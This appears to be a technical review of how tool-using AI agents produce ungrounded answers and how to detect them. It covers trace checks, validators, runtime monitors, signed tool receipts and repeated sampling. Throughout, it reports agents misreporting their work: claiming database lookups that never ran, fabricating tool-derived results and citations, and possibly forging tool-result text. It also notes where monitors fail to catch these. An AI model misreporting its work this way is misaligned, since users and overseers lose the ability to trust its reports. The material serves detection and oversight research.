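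An agent can also keep searching when it would do better to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, replaced search results with paragraphs about unrelated subjects. When asked, the models almost always recognised the results as useless, but most of them kept searching until they ran out of steps. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row. It chose to answer only one of these questions at that point, but when the harness made it answer, it got 114 (40 percent) right with no help from the search.

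All 284 answers were ungrounded, however, and nothing in the search results could have told a user which ones were right.

Giving a model general permission to answer from memory can make it stop searching too early. Zhang and colleagues told models that they could also answer from their own knowledge. The permission was meant for failed searches, but it often led Qwen3-8B to give up on searches that would have worked. In tests where the search tool began working again after three failures, the model answered 55 percent of the questions before it had seen a genuine result.

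When a search fails, an agent could report the failure and then give an answer from memory, labelled as unverified. Models rarely do this unprompted. Among 5,111 replies that Sethi and colleagues classified, only one gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

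## Signs in the text and references of an ungrounded list

Models rarely label answers they write from memory, so a reader who has only the finished list must look for clues in the text. At best, those clues can show that an entry is false, which suggests that the agent was writing from memory. The four correct grants in the invented list match the database, so nothing about them could reveal that no query ran.

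### What the wording suggests

An answer may begin "According to the grants database" but give no link or record number. Gurram and Soni both saw models write such phrases when no tool had run, so the phrase alone is very weak evidence of a lookup. But a real lookup can also produce such an answer, because an internal database has no public links and a chat interface may drop references before displaying the answer.

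Missing references are an equally unreliable sign that a model skipped its tools. On Jeong's main set of biomedical questions, GLM-5.1 made the most tool calls of the three models, averaging 12.6 per question, but had the lowest citation rate, 3.9 percent. DeepSeek-V4 skipped its tools most often and had a citation rate of 38.5 percent.

A list with exactly the requested number of items may also be ungrounded. Barali and Paudel's experiments partly support this sign, because models padded their lists when given a minimum. But if a user asks for ten papers on malaria, a search will find thousands and a good agent will pick ten. An exact count is suspicious only to someone who knows that fewer items exist than the user requested.

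A list with the same level of detail in every entry may be ungrounded, but this is only a rule of thumb. Real records often have gaps, such as an undisclosed amount, while a model writing from memory can fill every field. Usman's finding that a required field prompts models to invent a value gives the rule some support. However, a grounded list can also be uniform if the database makes staff complete every field, or if the agent leaves out details that some of the records lack.

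Names that follow a pattern are hard to judge by eye. In *ResearchMath-14K*, Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models attempt research-level mathematics problems and checked the references in the models' reasoning. The fakes were mostly invented titles and author attributions, such as "On the holomorphic equivalence of the Koras–Russell cubic", credited to J. Winkelmann. The Koras–Russell cubic is a real mathematical object, and the title sounds like many genuine ones. The researchers identified the fakes by searching for them. Real charities have predictable names too, so a name like "River Valley Youth Centre" doesn't show whether a charity exists.

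Facts newer than the model's training cutoff provide better evidence. *LiveBrowseComp* found that models working from memory can answer almost no questions about very recent facts, so a correct recent entry is strong evidence that the agent looked something up, unless the user supplied the fact. The reader has to confirm the entry, since a model can put any date on an invented grant. A list with nothing recent is weaker evidence that the agent didn't look anything up, because the foundation may have made no recent grants or the search engine may favour older pages.

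### Length as a warning sign

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone can detect hallucinations about as well as elaborate detectors. The study tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on short factual questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged which answers were hallucinated. The study compared length with five detectors that use token probabilities, internal states or differences between repeated answers to the same question.

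The table gives each method's average AUROC over three datasets. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
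| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral, average length beat every detector except semantic entropy. On Llama, the length of a single answer came last, narrowly behind eRank. A reader usually has just one answer, and the longer of two answers was the hallucinated one only about two times in three.

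Some of this signal may come from how the study labeled answers. It counted refusals as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I could not find that information" is longer than a correct one-word answer. Length may therefore partly indicate refusals rather than invented answers.

The result is more damaging to the detectors and their benchmarks. Eigenscore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across several answers, had a correlation with length of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may largely be a compute-heavy way to measure length. Detectors that track length score well on many benchmarks because the answers are labelled with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises long answers even when they are right. On one dataset, perplexity's AUROC on Mistral was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Repeating the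 sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, raised a detection score on the same dataset from 0.852 to 0.964.

The models in that study are old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), a test of models that read images, found that answer length identified one class of uncertain questions better than semantic entropy did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the AUROC was 0.78 for length and 0.67 for semantic entropy.

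A detector's score therefore means little unless it beats that of a length-only classifier on the same test. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated answers with correct ones of similar length, which reduced the AUROC of a length-only classifier to between 0.500 and 0.530. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested its detector separately on four bands of answer length and obtained at least 0.955 in each, so the detector must be measuring something other than length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no consistent link between its uncertainty scores and length, even though one model's hallucination rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of answers to 85 percent in the longest.

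The amount of hedging in an answer can also simply reflect its length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), counting words like "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems gave an AUROC of 0.807. After the researchers removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error partly because they make more claims, even if each claim is just as reliable as those in a shorter answer. A longer list is less likely to be fully correct for the same reason.

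Length is a poor sign of whether a list is grounded, because it depends mostly on the request. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found an AUROC of 0.782 for length overall but only 0.449 on narrow questions, where all the answers were short. Ten invented grants take up about as much space as ten real ones, and a query that returns 200 records will produce a long, fully grounded list.

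### Links that lead nowhere

Readers can check the references in an answer. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links cited by ten models and agents that could search the web. When a link was dead, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and counted the link as invented if there was none. A saved copy meant that the page had existed and gone offline.

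Depending on the system, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of the links were dead, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent were dead with no saved copy. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may differ. Because the archive is incomplete, some of the "invented" links may have been real pages that nobody saved.

Grounded answers can contain dead links too. About 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once been real pages, which suggests that the agent found them through an out-of-date search index. Four other OpenAI models together produced roughly 109 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues consider this consistent with links that didn't come from search results, but they couldn't inspect the companies' retrieval systems to confirm it.

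An agent can also remove dead links without making its answer better grounded. When the researchers gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell below 1 percent for all three, including a drop from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1. The checker tests only whether a page exists, so a working link to an irrelevant page passes.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

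A reference must point to a source that exists and that supports the claim. Jeong checked both requirements for the citations that three models produced while working on unsolved biomedical questions. About 35 of 4,863 citations, or 0.7 percent, failed to resolve to a real record. Of the citations that did resolve, GLM-5.1, used as a judge, rated 15.9 percent as pointing to the wrong paper, meaning one that didn't support the claim. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put the rate at 10.6 percent.

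In one case, a model stated that an mRNA vaccine remained about 91 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a PMID, the number that identifies an article in the PubMed database. That PMID belonged to an eye study that didn't mention vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text, but a reader who opened the cited article might have wrongly concluded that the claim was false.

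| Model | Resolving citations judged | Supported | Partly supported | Wrong paper, GLM-5.1 judging | Wrong paper, Opus 4.7 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Fewer than four in ten citations fully supported their claims, so the wrong-paper rate may understate the problem. But the judges usually saw only titles and abstracts, and human non-experts flagged fewer wrong papers in a spot-check. Jeong's full-text check of 149 citations gave a rate of 16.1 percent, close to GLM-5.1's original figure.

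The 0.7 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of models. About 15 percent of GLM-5.1's citations failed to resolve, compared with less than half a percent for each of the others, but it contributed only a small share of the citations. If each model counted equally, the rate would be about 5 percent.

The numbering system probably matters too. PubMed numbers its articles more or less consecutively, so an invented PMID in the range already used will usually belong to some article, and so pass the existence test but fail the support test. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, has used only a small part of its number range, so an invented trial number will usually fail to resolve. Most of GLM-5.1's fabricated identifiers were trial numbers, some of which it gave "based on training knowledge".

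Jeong's reference answers, which a language model also wrote, fit this explanation. Nearly all their PMIDs resolved, but about 74 percent pointed to papers that didn't support the claim. Checking whether a PMID exists therefore catches almost no invented ones, and a low failure rate is little evidence that the references are sound.

The existence test can also flag real references as fabricated. Jeong's first automated check overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it treated temporary errors from overloaded servers as missing records. A program that checks references should retry after such an error and count a reference as missing only when a successful search finds no record of it.

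### Why mathematics looks worse

Son and colleagues found that 17.6 percent of 19,864 individual references in mathematics were fake, about 25 times the biomedical rate of 0.7 percent. Jeong contrasts the biomedical rate with a fabrication rate of about 54 percent from the same study, but that figure is the share of 720 reasoning traces that contained at least one fake reference.

The biggest difference between the two studies is probably access to tools. Jeong's agents could copy identifiers from their search results. The mathematics models had no internet access, so any reference not given in the problem had to come from memory. The kind of reference also matters, because an invented title rarely matches a real paper, while an invented PMID often matches a real record.

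The subject itself may not matter much. Among the links that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited with web search available, Rao and colleagues found that 4.0 percent were dead in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare, the reverse of the contrast that Jeong draws. (Some of those dead links were probably real pages that had gone offline.)

Newer models in the mathematics study produced 5.6 times as many references per trace as their predecessors and 5.0 times as many fake ones, so the share that was fake hardly changed overall. Kimi K2 averaged 1.9 references per trace, 0.1 of them fake, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 60.0, 8.3 of them fake. Son and colleagues suggest that training with search tools teaches models to cite sources habitually, even when the tools are missing. If so, training meant to ground answers also makes ungrounded ones look better sourced. However, they didn't test this explanation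 against other differences between the generations.

The fake references were also clustered, with all 3,492 occurring in 389 traces. That is an average of about nine per trace, although repeated mentions of the same fake may inflate the number. Once a reader has confirmed one fake reference in an answer, the others deserve much more suspicion.

In mathematics, too, checking that a cited source exists doesn't catch every false citation. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing proofs, reports that strong models such as GPT-5.5 often cited real sources that didn't contain the stated theorem. The models also invented theorems and links. *QED* gives no exact rate, but these errors can be serious because a proof may depend entirely on a theorem that doesn't exist.

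### When a true item looks invented

Readers and models can also mistake a real item for an invented one because it is unfamiliar. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

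*Wired* attributed the errors to the models' training cutoffs. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, disputes this. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the centre asked it the same question two days after the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so it's more likely that ChatGPT hadn't searched the first time. The extra news coverage available by then may also have helped. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its chatbot made its error because the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it.

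A model assigned to catch fabrications can make the same mistake. *We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a small firm's news-screening agent dismissed a real Anthropic announcement as a probable hallucination. The announcement was about a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment, and it included a result about resetting a quantum computer's laser in 6 seconds instead of 150. The agent treated that odd detail as a sign of fabrication, but opening the announcement showed it was real. Earlier, a panel of models at the same firm had unanimously rejected a genuine research finding because its date fell after their training. Telling the models the current date stopped those rejections.

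These individual cases don't show how common the error is, but they do show why asking a second model whether an entry "looks real" can be risky, particularly for an obscure list. A successful query of the grants database would return recipients that neither the reader nor any model has heard of. Removing the unfamiliar names would discard the grants that only a lookup could have found.

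## Checking an answer against the record of tool calls

A person or program with access to the trace can compare the list with the tool results entry by entry, without having to judge whether a grant sounds real. Chatbot users rarely see a trace, so in practice the developer, or an auditor who can read the developer's logs, has to make the comparison.

### Six checks, in order

The user asked for every grant the foundation made in 2025. Someone checking the answer would ask:

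1. Did the agent call a suitable tool? Here that means "query_grants", or anything else that reads the grants database.
2. Did the call execute? The trace must contain a result for the call as well as the request.
3. Did the call have the right arguments? The year has to be 2025, with no filter that the user didn't ask for.
4. Did the tool return data? An error message, an empty list and a result that breaks off halfway are all different from seven complete rows.
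5. Does each grant in the answer appear in the data?
6. Does the answer leave out any grant that the tool returned?

If the agent made no call, or made one that has no result in the record, every entry in the answer is ungrounded. The check therefore has to look for a result that carries the call's identifier. In the parser fault that Gurram traced, the model wrote a correct call that the harness never ran, so a program that only searched the trace for "query_grants" would have passed those runs.

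The order matters because a bad run can pass the later checks. If the agent queried 2024 by mistake and copied the result accurately, only comparing the year in the call with the year in the request reveals the error.

When an agent makes several calls, for example to fetch a long result page by page, the checker combines the results of the calls that were suitable, executed and correct. Leaving out a returned item is a fault here because the user asked for *every* grant, but it would not be if the user had asked for only a selection.

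### Scoring the grants list

The grounded share is the fraction of entries in the list that a tool result supports. Precision is the fraction of entries that are correct, and recall is the number of correct entries divided by the number of grants in the database.

The invented list had ten entries, and four were right. The agent ran no query, so the list's grounded share is 0/10. Its precision against the seven real grants is 4/10, and its recall is 4/7. The table compares that run with four others the same agent might have produced.

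| Run | Grounded | Precision | Recall | First check to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No query; ten grants from memory | 0/10 | 4/10 | 4/7 | Suitable call |
| Query returns all seven; agent lists the same ten anyway | 4/10 | 4/10 | 4/7 | Entries in the data |
| Query returns four of the seven; agent lists those four | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/7 | None, unless the result gives a total |
| Query for 2024 returns five grants; agent gives them as grants for 2025 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/7 | Arguments |
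| Query returns all seven; agent lists all seven | 7/7 | 7/7 | 7/7 | None |

The first two runs end in the same text, so scoring them against the database gives the same precision and recall. The trace distinguishes them, which matters because they need different repairs. The first agent needs to search, while the second needs to use what it found.

A checker that finds no query can easily get the 0/10 wrong by running a query itself and reporting four matches. Those matches show only that the four entries are true, not that the agent retrieved them.

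### What counts as a match

A program needs a rule for when an entry "appears" in the data, and a loose rule overstates the agent's accuracy. Suppose that two of the three garbled grants have the wrong amount and one has the wrong recipient. A checker that compared only recipients would count six entries as correct, which raises precision to 6/10 and recall to 6/7.

A program that compares every field also has to check that the recipient, amount and year in each entry come from the same row. If it looks for each value anywhere in the result, an answer that swapped the amounts of two grants would pass, because both recipients and both amounts are in the data. Gurram lists this as a limit of the checker described below, which looks for supporting values across a whole task instead of record by record. If the database has record numbers, the simplest remedy is to make the agent give one with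 each entry.

A rule can also be too strict, for example if it treats "$40,000" and "40000.00" as different amounts, or "14 March 2025" and "2025-03-14" as different dates. Gurram's program ignores case, spacing and accents, and converts dates and times to one format. It also accepts simple values that an agent works out from the data, such as an average or a highest price. Without time conversion, measured accuracy on the baseline runs fell from 46.8 to 44.1 percent. Without derived values, it fell to 45.0 percent. None of 20 such choices moved the figure by more than 2.7 points, but these were mostly short answers about weather and appointments, and a long list gives a matching rule many more chances to make a mistake.

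### What the search records contain

A developer's own harness runs a tool like "query_grants", so it has the complete call and result and only needs to save them. But the model provider usually runs web search, so the developer sees only what the provider sends back. The table shows where the current interfaces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put this information, according to OpenAI's web search guide, Anthropic's *Web search tool* and Google's guide to grounding with its search engine.

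| | Responses API (OpenAI) | Messages API (Anthropic) | Interactions API (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search | "web_search_call" | "server_tool_use", with the name "web_search" | "google_search_call" |
| The query | In the call's "action" | In the call's "input" | "queries", in the call's "arguments" |
| What came back | "sources", a list of web addresses sent on request | "web_search_tool_result", with addresses, titles and encrypted page text | "google_search_result", with search suggestions for display |
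| Links from the answer to pages | "url_citation" | "citations", with up to 150 characters of quoted text | "url_citation", with the start and end of the passage |

The model decides whether to search, so a response with no search entry is normal, and software that needs a search to have happened must check for the entry. Sample code in both the OpenAI guide and the Google guide prints only the final text. A developer who copies it and logs only its output will have no record of whether a search took place.

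A stated intent to search doesn't count as a search. In Google's sample response, the need to look up a football result appears in a "thought" entry, and the search call follows as a separate entry. If the record contained only the thought, no search would have happened.

OpenAI notes that the full list of sources from a web search is often longer than the list of citations, so an entry without a citation may still be based on a page the agent opened. The response doesn't include the full list unless the developer requests "web_search_call.action.sources". The same record shows whether the agent searched, opened a page, or looked for text within a page.

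When a Claude search hits a limit or an internal error, Anthropic's API still returns HTTP status 200, the standard success code, and puts the error inside the result. A search that works but matches nothing also returns 200, with an empty list. A log that keeps only the status code therefore doesn't show whether a search found anything.

With newer versions of that tool, the trace can also contain more than what reached the model. Claude can write a short program that filters the search results, and then only the program's output reaches the model. A checker should match entries against this filtered output, because in the raw results it could find support for a grant in a row that never reached the model. Developers can also configure the interface to leave these nested searches out of the response, so missing search blocks don't prove that no search ran.

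Google's *Migrating to the Interactions API* describes the new interface as exposing exactly what the model retrieved, and its sample search result contains a line of retrieved text. The sample in the search guide, however, contains only a snippet of web code for displaying suggestions. Checking a few real responses first would show whether this field contains text to match entries against.

Many programs still use Google's older "generateContent" interface, which keeps its record in a separate object called "groundingMetadata". The queries are in "webSearchQueries", the pages in "groundingChunks", and the links between passages and pages in "groundingSupports". Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* lists low source relevance among the reasons this object may be missing. If it's missing, the answer has no documented support, but the model may still have searched.

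For web searches, the providers' records show whether the agent searched, what for and usually where it looked. They are much less useful for checking whether a page contains a given entry, because the page text is absent or encrypted. Someone has to reopen the pages, which may have changed since the search. Searches of a developer's own files are easier to check. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the same interface, describes a "file_search_call" record that can include the retrieved text, along with a status such as "completed", "incomplete" or "failed".

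### A program that recomputes the right answer

Gurram automated most of these checks in a validator program and used it to re-score thousands of runs in which the tools were simulated. Nearly all the tools return the same output for the same arguments, so the validator can work out what a correct call would have returned. As a test, it repeated 10,396 successful calls from the logs and got the recorded output every time, except for forecast dates, which depend on the day of the run.

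The validator has four components, and an answer is correct only if it passes all that apply.

| Component | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every call that the task required, in the right order where order matters |
| Parameters | The arguments that the harness actually executed match the request |
| State | If the task changes data, the successful changes are exactly the ones requested |
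| Answer | Every required value is present, and the correct tool output supports every value of a type the program can recognise |

Output from a call with the wrong arguments doesn't count as support. By this standard, the list of 2024 grants fails on both the call's arguments and its own contents.

Gurram compared the validator with two other methods. The first, a cruder one that the same test had used before, matched the answer's text against a stored reference. But the references described the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and didn't contain the answers. An answer passed if it included any of the reference's first few longer words, so a made-up forecast that mentioned Mumbai was marked correct. The second was a panel of three judging models, which read the same references.

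| Model | Text matching | Three judging models | Validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 34.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 43.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 20.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.3% | 30.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.4% | 29.4% | 5.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94 percent of these 306 runs. Text matching still scored it at 63.4 percent, above o3-mini, which the validator ranked highest (on only 35 runs). The judging models did little better, scoring Gemini above GPT-4.1-nano, which nearly always called its tools.

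Part of the gap comes from the references, since text matching against real answers would have caught most of the made-up temperatures. But even a good check of the answer alone passes some faulty runs. Of 1,040 runs that only read data, the answer component accepted 49.4 percent, while the full validator accepted 41.5 percent. In about 8 percent of runs, the values in the answer passed but the calls behind them were missing or wrong.

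### Where human graders went wrong

Three people also graded 100 of the runs, and the validator could score 85 of those. It agreed with the majority of the graders on 67 and disagreed on 18. Gurram then compared each disputed answer with the recomputed tool output. The output supported the validator in 16 cases and the graders in none, and the other two were ambiguous. In one of these, the agent had named an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

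In eight of the 18 cases, the agent described a plausible result without having run any tool. In four more, it correctly refused a request, such as booking a time slot that was already full, but the graders marked it wrong because the reference was written as if the booking had gone ahead.

The graders had the same vague references as the judging models, so even careful grading could show whether an answer suited the task but not whether it came from a tool. They were unanimous on 91 of the 100 runs. People who review an agent's lists without the trace have the same limitation, and agreement between reviewers won't reveal it.

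The score of 16 to 0 somewhat overstates how well the validator did, because the recomputed output used to settle the disputes is also the validator's standard. Only one person settled them, and Gurram wrote the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data. These problems don't affect the eight runs without a tool, since the logs show that no tool ran.

A more practical limit is that someone has to specify the correct calls for each task, which is easy to get wrong. The test came with stored sequences of correct calls, but Gurram found that 360 of the 945 sequences that could be checked contradicted the request, for example by naming a different product. The validator works from the request instead. When it used the stored sequences, measured accuracy dropped from 46.8 to 27.5 percent. It also had to leave out tasks with relative dates such as "tomorrow" or with no definite answer.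 The correct calls are easy to specify for "List every 2025 grant" but not for "Name some foundations that fund malaria research".

### Two cheaper checks

Specifying correct calls takes effort, so Gurram also tried simpler rules that need only the agent's own output and logs.

One check is the fixed rule behind the fabrication rates given earlier, which flags a run if no tool returned anything and the answer still reports a tool-derived result or action. Gurram compared the rule with the verdicts of GPT-4.1-mini on 734 runs without a tool call. The rule flagged 331 runs, and the judge agreed on 319 of them, a precision of 96.4 percent. The judge found about 480 fabrications in all, so the rule's recall was 66.3 percent. A flag is therefore good evidence of fabrication, but many unflagged runs may also contain fabrications. No human labels exist yet for these runs, so both percentages measure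 only agreement with GPT-4.1-mini.

Interpreting the text is the difficult part of that rule. Checking whether any tool returned anything only requires a look at the log. If none did and the request clearly requires the database, the answer is ungrounded.

The other attempt was a monitor that, while the agent was running, withheld an answer after a second failed tool call or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. Checking a run took about seven microseconds.

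The monitor reduced wrong answers mostly by withholding a third of all answers. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 percent, by the text-matching method. Withholding as many answers at random would have cut the share to 37.1 percent, so the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold accounted for only about 4 of the 23 points.

The validator removed even that advantage. It could score 475 of the tasks, and the monitor had withheld the agent's answer on 186 of them. In a parallel run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini's results vary between identical runs, which may explain part of the shortfall, but there's no sign that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

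The number rule did particularly badly. It withheld 62 answers, but judged by text matching, only about a quarter of those tasks had gone wrong in the parallel run. One cause was that the rule treated list numbering as data. A numbered list of seven grants contains the figures 1 to 7, and if the database returned no such figures, the rule would reject the list even if it was grounded. The rule also split dates into parts and looked for each part separately.

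Those faults are easy to fix by removing the list numbers and reading each date as one value, but the repaired rule would still pass an invented recipient with a real amount. The monitor also cannot detect tool bypass, because there is no tool result to compare the answer with. It missed calls with wrong but valid arguments too, since these run without an error. For those calls, Gurram suggests comparing the arguments with details in the request, such as the city or patient it names. In a replay, that check separated altered calls from normal ones, but partly because of how the experiment had altered them.

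### Signed receipts

All these checks assume that the record is genuine. If the harness has the model and the tools write to the same text, the model can write something that looks like a tool result. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the harness issue a receipt for every call it executes, with a signature the model can't produce.

The signature relies on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from some data, and changing the data in any way changes the string. An HMAC is a hash that also depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute it. With *H* for an ordinary hash and *K* for the key, the signature is

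$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K\big(\text{receipt ID},\ \text{tool name},\ H(\text{input}),\ H(\text{output}),\ \text{time}\big)$$

The harness keeps the signing key hidden from the model. The model can copy a receipt it has received or make up a string that resembles one, but a made-up string will fail when the harness recomputes the signature.

The receipt also stores the number of results the tool returned and selected facts from them, such as names and prices. Basu states that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula for the signature doesn't include the count or the facts. To protect them, the harness would also have to sign them, or keep the full output and extract the count and facts from it again.

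Claims and receipts come together in four steps:

1. The harness executes the call, stores the receipt, and passes the output and the receipt's ID to the model.
2. The model writes its answer and adds a tag to each claim. The tag gives the kind of claim (direct tool output, inference, outside source, absence of results and so on) and the ID of the receipt behind it.
3. A checking program looks up each ID and verifies the signature.
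4. It compares the claim with the receipt. A stated count has to equal the stored count, a stated fact has to match the stored facts, and "nothing found" is acceptable only if the count is zero.

About 92 percent of Claude's responses included the tags, compared with 85 percent for open-weight models. The program treats an untagged response as entirely ungrounded, but it can still catch a wrong count or a receipt that doesn't exist without the tags.

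Basu tested the system on 1,800 written scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an error. It caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never ran, 87.6 percent of wrong counts and 91.3 percent of false reports that nothing was found. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of the scenarios without errors.

These rates are weak evidence of how well the program would work on real agents, because Basu inserted the errors into correct responses. For a fabricated call, Basu added a reference to a call that wasn't in the record. For a wrong count, "3 emails" might become "5 emails". The program looks for exactly these mismatches, but a model writing from memory rarely invents a call number and may give no reference. The reported overall detection rate of 91 percent also calls for caution, because the six types of error were equally common and their separate rates average only 87 percent.

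The program catches an invented receipt ID by checking the harness's own list and not finding it there. An unsigned log that the model can't edit would allow the same check. The signature is useful when the record is sent somewhere less protected, for example when a receipt passes through the conversation or from one agent to another.

ZeroClaw Labs' *Tool Receipts* documents a working version in which the receipts do pass through the conversation. The software signs the tool's name, arguments, result and time to produce a receipt, which it adds to the text of the tool result. It can also print a list of receipts below the reply. Users can't verify the receipts because only the running program has the key. Restarting the program replaces the key, so nobody can check older receipts. A permanent database of receipts is planned, but until it is available the system can't support an audit months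 later.

A valid receipt proves that a call ran and returned a particular output, but not that the agent used the output faithfully. If "query_grants" returns seven grants and the agent lists ten, comparing the counts exposes the error. If the agent lists seven but replaces three real grants with invented ones, the counts match, and the error can be found only by comparing each entry with the stored facts. A receipt is also valid when the call returned a partial result, queried the wrong year, or was run only to confirm a guess.

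Receipts don't make an agent search. ZeroClaw Labs states that they don't help when a model answers from prior knowledge instead of looking something up. In the original run, the agent listed ten grants without running a query, so the harness would have issued no receipt and found no bad signature.

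## Detecting ungrounded items without a record of tool calls

Users who can't see the trace can ask the agent again or look the entries up elsewhere, and those who run the model on their own computers can also examine its hidden states. These methods can expose false entries, but they give only indirect evidence about grounding because none of them shows whether a tool ran.

### Asking the same question several times

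A model tends to repeat facts it has learned well and to vary its guesses. Repeated sampling uses this difference:

1. Send the same request several times, each in a new conversation, with the model picking its tokens at random.
2. Match the entries across the lists, for example by recipient and amount.
3. Count how many lists contain each entry.
4. Flag the entries that appear in too few lists.

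Suppose the agent answers the grants question from memory five times. The first list is the one with ten entries, four of them correct.

| Entries in the first list | Correct? | Number of lists containing each, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two large grants | Yes | 5, 5 |
| Two small grants | Yes | 4, 2 |
| Three garbled grants | No | 5, 2, 1 |
| Three invented grants | No | 1, 1, 1 |

Keeping only the entries that appear in at least three lists leaves three correct grants and one false one. Precision rises from 40 to 75 percent, but recall falls from 4/7 to 3/7 because the filter drops one correct grant. The false entry survives because the model gives the same wrong amount every time, perhaps after learning it from a misprint in a news article.

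None of the four surviving entries is grounded. An agent that queried the database every time would also repeat its entries, so a high count could result from a lookup, accurate recall or a learned mistake. A low count is more informative because the same query to an unchanged database returns the same rows. A list that changes from run to run therefore probably didn't come from the database. This reasoning fails for a request such as "ten papers on malaria", where two good lists might have little in common.

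The best-known early version is SelfCheckGPT (2023), which compares an answer with other answers sampled from the same model. Semantic entropy, which researchers developed in 2023 and 2024, first groups the sampled answers by meaning. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*, then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers have the same meaning and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. *The Illusion of Progress* compared semantic entropy and other detectors with answer length.

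A single score for the whole answer is awkward for lists. *HalluScan* (2026) splits each of five answers into a set of claims, $S_1$ to $S_5$, and measures how much each pair overlaps. With *K* answers, the hallucination score is

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{j<k} \frac{|S_j \cap S_k|}{|S_j \cup S_k|}$$

Two lists of ten grants with four in common contain 16 different grants, so their overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. This score shows that the lists disagree but not which grants are false. Counting how many lists each grant appears in is more useful because it helps identify the false ones.

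Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested such counts on lists of academic papers. Ten models without search tools each received the same requests three times. Of the references that appeared in only one of the three lists, 28.6 percent matched a real publication, compared with 88.9 percent of those that appeared in at least two. Comparing different models worked even better. Only 16.5 percent of the titles that a single model gave matched a real publication, compared with 95.6 percent of those that three or more models gave.

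That is a large improvement for three times the computation of a single request. However, the filter also discards real papers, since more than a quarter of the references that appeared once were real. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of 13 models, found that real references recurred more often than invented ones but were still far from perfectly stable, with an average stability score of at most 0.58, compared with at most 0.23 for invented ones. The real references that recurred most were famous papers, so the filter works worst for obscure items, which users are most likely to need a search to find.

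### False answers that never change

Repeated sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan et al., 2026) asked four small models short factual questions three times each. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered "baseball" all three times, but the correct answer was football. Depending on the model and dataset, models gave the same wrong answer at least twice on 16 to 77 percent of the questions they got wrong all three times, and Naser's rule would have kept those answers.

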